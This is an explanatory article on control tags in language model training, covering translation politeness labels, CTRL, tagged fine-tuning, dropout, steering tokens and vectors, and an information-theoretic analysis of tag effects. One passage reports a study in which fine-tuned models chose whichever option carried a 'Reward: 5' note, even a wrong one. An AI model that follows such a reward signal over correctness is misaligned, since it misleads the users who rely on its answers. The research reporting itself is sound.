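# Control tags in language model training: how they steer outputs and when they take effect

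## What a control tag is

A control tag is a short label that developers attach to a language model's training examples. It names a property of the text, such as length, language or quality, so that a user can put the same label in a prompt and get text with that property.

An early example comes from machine translation. German has a familiar word for "you" (*du*) and a polite one (*Sie*), while English has only one, so an English sentence often doesn't show which German form to use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) trained a translation system on film subtitles, with a politeness label at the end of many of the English sentences. The same trained system then translated "Are you kidding?" as "Machen Sie Witze?" with the polite label and "Machst du Witze?" with the informal one.

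On 2,000 test sentences that contained some form of "you", the polite label led to polite German in 86% of outputs, and the informal label led to informal German in 92%. Most of the remaining outputs used neither form. A tag's follow rate is the share of outputs that have the property the tag specifies, and both rates here are high. Other tags have much lower follow rates, and some that appeared throughout training have little or no effect when a user sets them afterwards. This is the main puzzle about control tags, since the method itself is so simple.

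A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, typically prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can introduce tags at any of these stages.

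Call the prompt x, the output y and the tag m. An ordinary model learns p(y | x), the probability of an output given a prompt. A tagged model learns p(y | x, m), which D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Treasure Hunt*, write out token by token:

p(y | x, m) = p(y₁ | x, m) · p(y₂ | x, m, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, m, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each output token depends on the prompt, the tag and the output tokens before it. Nothing else about the model has to change. Training still rewards it for giving high probability to the actual next token, and no part of the architecture treats the tag as a command. The model learns to rely on the tag if it helps with that prediction, but the tag helps little when the prompt already contains the same information.

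A label is a control tag if it appeared next to matching examples during training and someone can set it at inference, when people use the finished model. The label can be a new token or a few ordinary words. D'souza and colleagues write theirs in plain text and encode them like any other text. The property a tag names, such as politeness, is called its attribute.

### What the tag supplies

Text without a tag still comes from somewhere, and the model has to work out where. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a simplified corpus in which every text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. Write f for the source. An untagged model then predicts

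p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) · p(f | context)

The first factor is the probability of the next token if the text comes from source f. The second is the probability that the text comes from f, given the text so far. The model's prediction is the sum of these products over all sources, which is an average of the first factor weighted by the second.

For example, using invented numbers, the wording of the context "Sourdough bread is" might imply a 0.6 probability that the text comes from an encyclopedia and 0.4 that it comes from a forum.

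| Next word | Encyclopedia tag | Forum tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "made" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.200 |
| "amazing" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.046 |

The last column is the weighted average: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 for "made", and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.046 for "amazing". Without a tag, "made" is more than four times as likely as "amazing". The forum tag makes "amazing" twice as likely as "made".

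Without a tag, the model averages the sources' probabilities for each word, but its text usually settles into one source within a few words rather than blending encyclopedia and forum. The context determines how likely each source is. Suppose the program happens to pick "amazing". The forum contributed 0.040 of that word's 0.046 probability, so the probability that this is a forum text rises from 40% to 87%. If the program had picked "made", that probability would have fallen to 10%.

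A model without a label can also overuse the more common form. In the subtitle test, the human translators used the informal form in 67% of the sentences where they used either form. Without a label, the system of Sennrich and colleagues used it in 81%. This is probably because the system searched for a highly probable translation instead of drawing one at random, and such a search favours the form that is already more likely.

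A tag gives the model f as an input, so the model predicts p(next | context, f), and the term p(f | context), its estimate of f from the context, drops out. Castillo and colleagues care about this because that term "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few Reddit-like sentences can push an untagged model into writing like Reddit, whatever its operator wanted.

The context still affects the output, though. Sennrich and colleagues found that "You foolish boy" was translated with the familiar *du* even under the polite label, and they point out that neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech. The equation also describes a model that has already learned to use f, and training may not produce such a model.

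### Instructions, soft prompts and steering vectors

A plain instruction such as "answer formally" often works without a tag. Fine-tuning has taught current models to follow requests in general, so the instruction needs no training of its own. Anyone who can type a prompt can give one, including for things no developer thought of, whereas a tag has only the values that appeared in training. However, a tag is a fixed label, and developers can look up exactly which training examples it accompanied. Instructions have no such fixed form, and *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as brittle because prompts that mean the same thing can produce different behaviour. The boundary between tags and instructions is not perfectly sharp, since a tag that consists of the English word "formal" might work partly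 because the model knows the word, apart from any tagged examples.

Training a soft prompt changes the prompt and leaves the model's parameters fixed, whereas training with a control tag adapts the parameters to a fixed piece of text. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the model and trained only a few vectors, placed before the vectors for the input's tokens. For their largest model, which had 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors had 20,480 trainable numbers. These vectors need not match any word, so a user cannot type them. Whoever runs the model has to feed them in or offer them as a named option.

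The terms in this area can be misleading. The "steering tokens" of Radevski and colleagues are soft prompts, with one learned vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in French or using 10 to 50 words. The same frozen model serves as the teacher, which is given a written instruction, and the student, which is given the vector instead. Training adjusts the vector until the two sets of output probabilities match. Another learned vector represents "and". Radevski and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of behaviours in which at least one had not been used to train the "and" vector. The learned vectors satisfied both requests in 76.9% of outputs, compared with 71.8% for written instructions. On pairs from the training set, both methods scored about 91%.

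Steering vectors act further inside the model, on its activations, which are long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. A steering vector is a learned quantity that the operator adds to the activations during generation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the method's advantages: it leaves the parameters unchanged and usually needs less data than fine-tuning. A common way to compute a steering vector is to take the average activations on texts that show a property and subtract the average on texts that do not. The operator can adjust the vector's strength, which a tag does not allow unless its values form a scale. Steering requires access to the model's internals.

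The results so far favour prompting over steering vectors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two small Gemma 2 models. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere, for example to fluency, task performance or safety. In Radevski and colleagues' test, a standard steering vector satisfied both requests in under 2% of cases, though strict word counts and letter case are hard targets for such a method. Neither comparison included a tag trained into the model's parameters, so neither shows where tags would rank.

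A tag is closer to an instruction than to the other two in who can set it. It is part of the same text stream as everything else, so anyone who can write to that stream can add a tag, unless the service filters it out. Castillo and colleagues regard the shared stream as the weakness. Their own model reads its control signals through a separate encoder, which the text cannot alter. This design takes account of the averaging argument, but its signals are not tags in the prompt by the definition used here.

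### From politeness labels to CTRL and back

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) put a token at the start of each input to name the target language, without changing the model's architecture. They credited the politeness work from earlier that year with the same idea. Google supported more than 100 languages at the time, so a separate model for every pair would in theory have meant about 10,000 models. The token also worked for language pairs that training had not covered. For example, a model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish.

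*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from translation to general text. Developers at Salesforce pretrained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, large for its day, on 140 GB of text. Each training sequence began with a "control code" for its domain. The codes did not require annotators because they were based on where the text came from, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums.

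In their samples, the horror code continued the words "A knife" with a scream and a weeping spider, while the reviews code produced "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0. For web pages, the code was the page's address, and users could invent new addresses. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text about Bush and Blair when its date was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and May when it was 2018.

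Keskar and colleagues also used the model to rank the codes for a given text. The model gives the probability of the text under each code, and Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into the ranking, which is the p(f | context) of the averaging equation. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the top match was a legal advice forum. Even punctuation could change the ranking. "Global warming is a lie" with a full stop matched forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories, but without the full stop, the top match was a forum for simple explanations. This sensitivity is a good reason to set the source explicitly.

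The CTRL paper illustrated control with samples but did not report how often outputs followed the tag. Lorandi and Belz (2026) later measured this in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They asked each system for text on world news, sports, business, or science and technology, and used three classifiers to judge the topic. CTRL's outputs were on topic about 41% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama 2 70B Chat, a general chat model given a plain instruction, and 84% for the best specialised system.

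The 41% is a poor score, but it is better evidence of how CTRL performs as a ready-made topic controller than of how often it followed the codes it was trained on. CTRL had no code for world news or sports, and the test used its fitness code for sports. The classifiers had learned their topics from news articles, whereas many of CTRL's codes stand for forums. CTRL's outputs were also extremely repetitive, with only 8.5% of their three-word sequences distinct, compared with at least 59% for every other system.

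By then the field had turned to prompting. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a written description or a few examples could direct a frozen model, and Lester and colleagues describe this as appealing because one general model can serve many tasks. Tags seemed to require more by comparison. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) groups CTRL with other training-based methods and says that they need labelled data and extra computation, and that the control they provide is tied to the one trained model.

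Tags have come back since 2025, for more than one reason. D'souza and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with ninety different tags, argue that everyday users cannot be expected to master prompt-writing. They add that many models are now served through an API, an interface that sends each prompt to the company's servers, so the company can add tags without the user seeing them.

Developers may also tag pretraining text to try to make a model learn faster from the same data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes doing this by starting every pretraining text with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict this line as well as the text; after that, the line served only as input. Faster learning alone would not show that a user could steer the finished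 model with those lines.

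## How tagged training data is prepared

Most of the work on tags comes before training starts. Developers decide which properties to tag and how finely to divide the values, label the examples, and choose the tag's wording and position. They also decide how often to omit the tags during training, so that the model still works when users leave them out.

D'souza and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, carried out all of these steps in one project. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 million examples in 23 languages. Their 90 tags fall into 13 categories: task, domain, format, style, source, language, programming language, two measures of quality and four of length. They also trained a baseline model on the same examples without tags.

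### Choosing what to tag

A model can learn a tag only if the attribute it marks varies in the training data. If every answer is in English, a tag for English appears with all of them and doesn't help predict any particular answer. A labeller must also be able to detect the attribute.

Text simplification, in which a model rewrites a difficult text in easier words, shows the need for variation. In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on medical, public administration, encyclopedia and news texts. Some models learned a tag for the reading level of the output, such as its US school grade, and others a tag for its length relative to the original. The reading-level tags worked more consistently, which Hubarava and Gao attribute to the data. In three of the four datasets, the simple version was on average about as long as the original, so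 there was little shortening to learn from.

A low error can hide this problem. On the public administration sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the specified length ratio by only 0.04 on average. But if nearly every specified ratio is close to 1, a model that ignores the tag and keeps the original length will also have a low error.

An older result suggests that the amount of data matters too. In *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, Martin, Villemonte de la Clergerie and colleagues (2019) trained a system called ACCESS on WikiLarge, the encyclopedia dataset that Hubarava and Gao also used. When its length tag specified 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the original length, the output lengths clustered around those values with little overlap. Martin and colleagues trained on all 296,402 sentence pairs, whereas Hubarava and Gao kept only 2,000. The length ratios in the full set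 also varied widely, although their average was near 1. Counting the examples at each value is therefore probably more useful than looking at the average.

Attributes that tend to change together are hard to control separately. Besides length, ACCESS had tags for similarity to the original, word rarity and grammatical complexity. When Martin and colleagues trained a model with only one of these three tags, the tag mainly shortened the sentence, probably because deleting words also makes a sentence less similar to the original, removes some rare words and simplifies the grammar. They then added the length tag in training and set it to 100% at inference, which made the other tags' own effects visible. A developer who wants to control one attribute may therefore have to tag another that tends to change with it.

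Martin and colleagues found that no combination of three or four tags was significantly better than the word-rarity and similarity tags together. They scored their systems with SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with the choices of human simplifiers. On the validation set, the score rose from 37.1 without tags to 39.4 with the word-rarity tag and 41.1 with both.

D'souza and colleagues chose some attributes, such as length, tone and quality, because users often want to set them. They chose others, such as task and domain, to mark rare types of examples. For instance, 75.8% of their programming examples involved writing new code, while very few involved repairing it. A repair tag gives those few examples a shared label that the model can use.

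### Labelling the examples

D'souza and colleagues' NeurIPS slides list three sources of labels: rules, dataset characteristics and a language model. Rules are the most exact, because a program that counts the words or paragraphs in an answer gives the same result every time. ACCESS computed all its tags this way, by comparing each original sentence with its simplification. But a rule may measure only a stand-in for the attribute. The word-rarity tag, for example, uses a word's frequency rank to estimate its difficulty.

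Tagging examples using information about their dataset takes almost no extra work. If a dataset consists of programming exercises, every example in it can receive the domain tag "Code". D'souza and colleagues also took their style, source and language tags from such information. However, a label for a whole dataset may be wrong for some of its examples. For instance, a collection of formal letters may contain a few chatty ones.

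D'souza and colleagues used Command R+, a multilingual language model from Cohere, to fill in the domain, task and format tags that were still missing. They gave it a definition of each category and told it to answer "Unspecified" when the right category was unclear. For domain and task, they also included worked examples in each language. They used a separate reward model, which scores answers, to add quality labels to part of the data.

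Under the published instructions, Command R+ was to classify the user's prompt, and the worked examples contained no answers. Classifying the prompt is reasonable for domain tags, since a medical question usually gets a medical answer, but it is risky for format tags. The instructions defined the JSON category as any task that involves generating, validating or processing JSON, a common data format. A question about why a JSON file won't load would therefore get the JSON tag, although a good answer might be a paragraph of advice. A model trained on such examples may learn that the tag means "the question is about JSON" instead of "the answer is in JSON". A label based only on the prompt also adds little information that the model couldn't infer from the prompt itself, so it is safer to label the output if the tag is supposed to control it.

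Label errors limit how well a tag can work. If 10% of the examples tagged "formal" are informal, a model that matched this data perfectly would write informally about 10% of the time when a user set the formal tag, assuming words are sampled in proportion to their probabilities. Label accuracy is then a rough ceiling on how often the model follows the tag. Systematic errors do more damage than random ones because the model can learn them as part of the tag's meaning.

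In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned open models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When they then moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The tendency to follow the note rose sharply with its reliability in training, so accurate labels carry a danger of teaching models to follow a label even when it is wrong. Errors may affect style tags differently, because the note pointed directly at an answer, which is an easier signal to use than a label for tone or quality.

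Hubarava and Gao found that deleting odd-looking examples did not consistently improve control. They removed pairs in which the "simple" version was no easier to read than the original, which made up 10–30% of the data. On the public administration texts, the average error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1.0 to 2.6 school grades, although some other models improved on other datasets. The deleted pairs were poor simplifications, but their tags were correct because a formula had computed them from the actual text. Deleting them reduced the amount and variety of training data.

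Hubarava and Gao also compared ways to split the data into training and test sets. A random split can give the two sets different mixes of reading levels, so the model may be tested on levels that were rare in its training data. They recommend checking for this mismatch before training, and they chose the split whose sets most closely matched the full data.

### Exact values or buckets

Some attributes, such as language, have natural categories. For numeric attributes, the developer has to decide how finely to divide the scale. Exact values allow precise requests, but each may occur in only a few examples. Grouping a range of values into a bucket provides more examples per tag, but the user can't choose a point within the bucket.

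D'souza and colleagues used both exact values and categories. Their length tags include exact counts as well as "concise", "medium" and "long". Their quality tags include the exact reward score and a bucket from 1, the best quarter, to 4, the worst. They calculated these quarters separately for each language. This is a sensible precaution because, if the reward model tended to give English answers higher scores, using the same cutoffs for every language would put mostly English answers in the top bucket, and the quality tag would partly indicate language.

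ACCESS divided each of its scales into steps of 0.05, up to a maximum of 2, which gives 40 values per tag. Finer steps may not help. Li and Shardlow (2024), in *How do control tokens affect natural language generation tasks like text simplification*, rebuilt ACCESS and found that an earlier version set its tags to values such as 0.249452 at inference. Only the first one or two digits affected the output, they observed, and the rest could make it worse. The training values were multiples of 0.05, so the model had no examples from which to learn what the later digits meant.

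Values at the ends of a scale can also produce bad output. When Martin and colleagues set the similarity tag to 0.25, the system turned a sentence about nature trails into an ungrammatical one about "Mechanical trails". A user interface should probably not offer every value the tag's format allows.

Tag values can be absolute or relative to the original text. Martin and colleagues used ratios, such as 80% of the original length, because these gave finer control in early experiments. Hubarava and Gao used absolute school grades for reading level. An absolute grade suits a teacher who needs a text for ten-year-olds, however difficult the original is.

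### Plain text or new tokens

D'souza and colleagues wrote their tags in plain text, as a short list of category names and their values. Plain-text tags require no change to the model's vocabulary, and the model may already have learned what a word like "French" means. A tag added to the vocabulary as a new token takes up less space and won't appear in ordinary text by accident, but its vector starts without a learned meaning.

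Li and Shardlow fine-tuned BART-base, a small language model, with tags in three forms: plain text, one new token for each complete tag, and separate tokens for the tag's name and value. Their scores on SARI, which measures the quality of a simplification, were 44.00, 44.02 and 44.04. None differed significantly from the 43.83 of the older system that they re-ran. In another comparison, they set every tag to its average value, and plain text scored lowest, with 43.3 against 43.8 and 44.0. These differences are small and give developers no strong reason to avoid plain text, although similar SARI scores do not prove that the outputs followed the tags equally well.

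The wording of a tag may matter less than one would expect, because training alone can give a tag its meaning. Jia and Wu found that their models came to rely on the tag even when it consisted of nonsense words. But the wording at test time did affect how strong the effect was, so the safest course is to use exactly the same text at inference as in training.

### In the prompt, the answer or both

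ACCESS put its tags only in the input, which is the simplest arrangement. Hubarava and Gao put theirs at the start of the answer, so whoever runs the model must be able to write the tag there before the model generates the rest.

D'souza and colleagues did both: the list of tags appeared after the prompt and again before the answer. They trained the model to minimise

L = −(1/|D|) Σ_d log p_θ(y_d, m_d | dropout(m_d), x_d)

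Here D is the set of training examples, |D| is the number of examples, and θ are the model's parameters. Each example d has a prompt x_d, an answer y_d and a full list of tags m_d. The function dropout(m_d) removes some or all of the tags from the copy in the prompt, while the copy before the answer stays complete.

The chain rule of probability splits each term into two parts:

log p(y, m | dropout(m), x) = log p(m | dropout(m), x) + log p(y | m, dropout(m), x)

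The first part trains the model to write the full list of tags. The model can copy any tags that are in the prompt but has to infer the missing ones. The second part trains the model to write an answer that fits the full list.

The same two steps happen at inference. If a user sets the domain to "Legal", the model should copy that tag into its own list and then write an answer that fits it. Either step can fail. The model may write a different value in its list, or it may write the right value and then produce an answer that doesn't match. If the user sets nothing, the model predicts the tag itself and then writes an answer based on it.

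*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which models first write an annotation and then a response based on it. The researchers then discard the annotation. An application that uses answer-side tags would also need to remove them, unless its users want to see them. The extra text also makes every answer a little slower and more expensive to generate.

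### Tag dropout

Tag dropout removes tags at random from training prompts so that the model gets practice with prompts that lack them. D'souza and colleagues combined two forms, removing all tags from a random share of the prompts and a random part of the tags from the rest. Both rates were 50% by default, so about half of the prompts had no tags and the others had about half of theirs.

To test whole-prompt dropout, the researchers trained models with different rates of it and kept the other dropout rate at 50%. They then gave the models untagged prompts from m-Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests translated into 23 languages, and compared the tags the models inferred with the assigned labels.

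| Prompts with no tags in training | Correct domain | Correct task | Correct format | Correct language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 53.6% | 47.4% | 99.2% |
| 70% | 75.1% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 99.1% |

The result in the first row is surprisingly bad, since a random guess among 23 languages would be right about 4% of the time and the language of a request is usually easy to recognise. In most cases, the model probably didn't write a usable list of tags. Training on lists with half their tags missing had taught it to fill gaps in a partial list, but didn't prepare it for a prompt with no list. Whole-prompt dropout fixed the problem, and a rate of 70% worked no better than 50%.

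Even with dropout, the inferred format tag disagreed with the assigned label more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may come from the labels, since many requests don't fit neatly into one format. The model still writes its answer after the tag it chose, so a poor guess could affect the answer.

D'souza and colleagues warn that too much dropout could keep the model from learning how tags relate to outputs. The table does not test this, because it shows how well the model infers tags, not how well it follows fixed ones. Their design offers some protection because the complete list of tags always appears before the answer. In a system with tags only in the prompt, the model learns nothing about a tag from an example that has lost it, so a high dropout rate would probably do more harm.

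A separate model can also fill in missing values. Li and Shardlow trained one to predict the best tag values for each sentence. The predicted values led to a SARI score of 42.8, compared with 44.6 for one carefully tuned set of values used for every sentence, although per-sentence values seem better suited to varied text. The prediction for grammatical complexity lowered the score most, and replacing it with a constant raised the score to 44.0.

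### Fine-tuning the model or learning only the tag

Once the data is ready, training is ordinary fine-tuning. Each run by D'souza and colleagues took about six hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. Adding an attribute later requires new labels and another run.

Radevski and colleagues keep the model frozen and train a new vector, called a steering token, for each new behaviour. They trained each vector using 50,000 prompts and ten wordings of the instruction, so that it would not depend on a particular phrase. For single behaviours, the vectors worked about as well as written instructions. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vectors succeeded in 92.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the instructions.

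This method requires a frozen model that can already follow the written instruction, because that model acts as the teacher. This works for "answer in French", but it would be harder for a tag such as "the top quarter of answers according to this reward model", because no short instruction conveys which answers the reward model scores highly. Plain-text tags don't have this limitation, since a tag from labelled data can represent any attribute that a labeller can measure, even if the model doesn't already understand a request for it.

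The two methods also combine attributes differently. Examples in the training data of D'souza and colleagues often have many tags, so the model is trained on lists of tags. Radevski and colleagues learned each vector separately, and the frozen model had never received two of them together, so they needed the additional "and" vector. While training it, they kept the behaviour vectors fixed so that the "and" vector had to learn how to join them, and they added a penalty if it became too similar to any of them.

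The learned "and" made a large difference. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on combinations that were not used to train the "and" vector. A response counts as a success only if it satisfies every request.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors placed side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Vectors joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Vectors joined by the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
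| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The advantage did not last when Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour, an answer in JSON. On the larger Qwen3-14B model, the vectors alone satisfied all four requests in 53.5% of cases, compared with 64.4% for instructions and 67.5% for both together. The results also now depended heavily on the order of the vectors. The best and worst orders of the same four vectors differed by 60 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 points for instructions.

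D'souza and colleagues did not measure how often an answer matched several tags at once, so there are no equivalent figures for plain-text tags. For a developer who can't retrain a model, steering tokens are a reasonable choice for one or two behaviours, preferably alongside a written instruction. Plain-text tags make more sense if a developer plans to fine-tune the model anyway, or if the attribute is hard to describe in words.

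### What training with tags achieved

D'souza and colleagues report two kinds of improvement that are easy to confuse. Training with tags may improve a model's answers even when nobody sets a tag afterwards, and the answers may also improve when a user sets one. Only the second kind of improvement shows that the tag works as a control.

| Test | Tags set at inference | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
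| Difficult user requests | None | Baseline and tagged model, each against Gemma2-9B | Win rate rose from 32.1% to 37.8% |
| Code repair | Tags for the task | Tagged model against baseline | Up to 14.1% relative gain |
| Answering in the requested language | Several, but not the language tag | Tagged model against baseline | Pass rate rose from 68.6% to 79.6% |
| Translation from English | Tags present in the prompt | Tagged model against baseline | 5 of 22 languages improved significantly |
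| Answer quality | Quality tags | Lowest setting against highest | Win rate over baseline rose from 48.2% to 56.5% |

The first result is the clearest evidence for training with tags. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged both models' answers against those of Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google. The tagged model's win rate was 5.7 percentage points higher than the baseline's, although the users' prompts contained no tags. The gain was 9.1 points in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as medicine and law.

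The experiment doesn't show why this happened. The model might benefit from identifying the domain and task before it answers. But the labels also contained information from Command R+ and a reward model that the baseline never received, and this extra information might explain the result instead.

For programming, D'souza and colleagues measured how often the model's first attempt passed the tests. The gains were again larger for rare tasks, at up to 14.1% for repairing code and 6.5% for translating it between programming languages, compared with 3.2% for writing new code. These are relative gains, so a 14.1% gain would raise a 20% success rate to about 23%. The tagged model was already better at repair when it inferred the tags itself, and setting them helped further, so the 14.1% combines both effects.

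In the language test, users asked for an answer in a particular language, and the response passed only if every line was in that language. The average pass rate across 14 languages rose by 11 percentage points. Russian gained the most, while Turkish fell from 84.7% to 78.6%. D'souza and colleagues left out the language tag because the request already named the language. The result therefore suggests that training with tags helped the model follow an ordinary instruction, but it doesn't show what happens when someone sets the language tag.

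Translation improved by a statistically significant amount for Spanish, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, but by no more than 1.2 points on a 100-point automatic quality measure. For the other 17 languages, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and eight of them were slightly negative.

The quality test shows that the tags controlled the answers, since only the tags changed and the model stayed the same. The reward model that had labelled the training data also judged the answers, so the result means that the tags moved them toward what this reward model scores higher. Human readers might not see the same improvement.

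D'souza and colleagues checked whether the output matched the tag for only two attributes, quality and length. They used task and domain tags to help the model, then measured whether its answers were correct or preferred. They never tested the style, source and format tags as controls. Developers who copy this set of tags therefore don't know how often a "formal" tag would produce formal writing or a "JSON" tag would produce JSON.

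## When a model has reason to read the tag

Training rewards a model for using a tag only to the extent that the tag adds information about the output that the prompt lacks. The politeness label used by Sennrich and colleagues added such information because an English "you" usually doesn't show whether the German should be formal or informal. A "medical" tag on a question about insulin mostly repeats what is clear from the question, so a model could predict the answer about as well without it.

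The condition has an exact form, which helps explain how a tag can appear in every training example and still have little effect.

### Conditional information

Let C be the prompt, F the tag and Y the output, as in the notation of Castillo and colleagues. The entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has seen the prompt. It is the average of −log p(y | c) over the data. H(Y | C, F) is the uncertainty for someone who has seen both the prompt and the tag. The difference is the conditional mutual information, or conditional information for short:

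I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

This is how much the tag reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already has the prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero if the tag and the output are independent given the prompt. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit.

### The cost of ignoring a tag

Castillo and colleagues prove that ignoring the tag raises the lowest loss a model can reach by I(Y; F | C)/L nats per token, where L is the number of tokens in the output.

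Let p be the true probabilities in the data and q the model's. The loss on one example is −(1/L) log q(y | c, f). Now fix a prompt and a tag, and average −log q over the outputs that occur with them. Adding and subtracting log p splits this average into two sums:

Σ_y p(y | c, f) · [−log q(y | c, f)] = Σ_y p(y | c, f) · [−log p(y | c, f)] + Σ_y p(y | c, f) · log [p(y | c, f) / q(y | c, f)]

The first sum on the right depends only on the data. Its average over all prompts and tags is H(Y | C, F). The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss per token is H(Y | C, F)/L.

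Suppose instead that the model gives the same probabilities whatever the tag is. Its average loss then depends only on how often each output follows each prompt, so the same split applies with p(y | c) in place of p(y | c, f). The lowest possible loss is now H(Y | C)/L. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives the result:

H(Y | C)/L − H(Y | C, F)/L = I(Y; F | C)/L

A model can recover this amount only by reading the tag. If the conditional information is zero, the two minimums are equal and a perfect predictor gains nothing from the tag.

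The information a tag adds about the output, beyond what the prompt provides, is easy to calculate when the tag has two values, such as "short" and "long", and a rule computes it from the output. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so this amount equals H(F | C) − H(F | C, Y), where F is the tag, C is the prompt and Y is the output. The output determines the tag, so the second term is zero. This leaves H(F | C), the uncertainty about the tag given the prompt, which equals −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) if the prompt predicts the tag correctly with probability a.

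| How often the prompt predicts the tag | Nats per example | Nats per token, 100-token output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0069 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.0033 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.0006 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that every prompt is equally informative. Real prompts vary, so a single accuracy figure can overstate what the tag adds. For example, if 80% of prompts determine the tag and the other 20% leave two tags equally likely, the best guess is right 90% of the time. But the tag adds only 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats, less than half the table's figure for 90% accuracy.

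The formula also applies to labels that come from the prompt alone, like some of those that Command R+ assigned for D'souza and colleagues. Once the prompt is fixed, such a label can't depend on the answer, so its conditional information is zero. It might still help a real model, because the formula assumes a model that extracts everything in the prompt. A small model that confuses legal and medical questions can benefit from a domain tag that an expert would find redundant.

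### What the result leaves open

The proof compares the best possible models and does not show how quickly a real one learns. In the 99% row of the table, reading the tag lowers the loss by only 0.0006 nats per token, so a training run could easily end before the model learns to do it.

A more serious gap is that the loss constrains the model's probabilities only for pairs of prompt and tag that occur in the training data. If every legal question in the training set has a formal answer, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write for a legal question with an informal tag. The model might apply what it learned about informality from other prompts, or it might write formally as usual. Users care most about these cases, because a person who sets a tag often wants something the prompt wouldn't produce without it.

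The information is also unevenly spread over the output. The chain rule splits it by token:

I(Y; F | C) = Σ_ℓ I(Y_ℓ; F | C, Y₁ … Y_ℓ₋₁)

A language tag is useful mainly at the first word, because once that word is in French, for example, the text itself shows the language. A length tag becomes useful again near the end, where the model must either stop or continue.

### Headlines and the articles they belong to

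In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest early test of a partly redundant tag. They fine-tuned BART-base, the same small model that Li and Shardlow used, to write headlines for news articles. They put a "short" or "long" tag in front of each article, depending on whether its real headline was under or over about 55 characters.

Headline length was partly predictable from the article. Chai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the tag from the article alone, and it was right for 73% of articles it had not seen, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, although the correlation was only 0.1. Some words were also predictive, such as "petfinder" and "saildrone" for short headlines and "usa today" for long ones.

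The correlation between mentions of USA Today and longer headlines is spurious. It helps the model predict the training data, but a user who asks for a short headline wants a short one even when the article mentions USA Today.

Chai and colleagues generated a headline for each test article under both tags. A tag is matched if it agrees with what one would expect from the prompt, and mismatched if it doesn't. They took the length of the real headline as the expected length. The outputs followed matched tags 89.6% of the time and mismatched tags 64.1% of the time.

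The tag clearly had an effect, because switching from the matched to the mismatched tag reduced the share of outputs in the real headline's length class from 89.6% to 35.9%. The article also had an effect, because outputs were the length the tag called for 89.6% of the time with the matched tag but only 64.1% of the time with the mismatched one.

Even if long headlines were easier for the model, that couldn't explain most of the difference. It could explain some of it, because 64% of the real headlines were long, so "long" was more common among the matched tags and "short" among the mismatched ones. But if the follow rate depended only on which tag was set, a matched rate of 89.6% would allow a gap of at most about 8 points, and the actual gap was 25.

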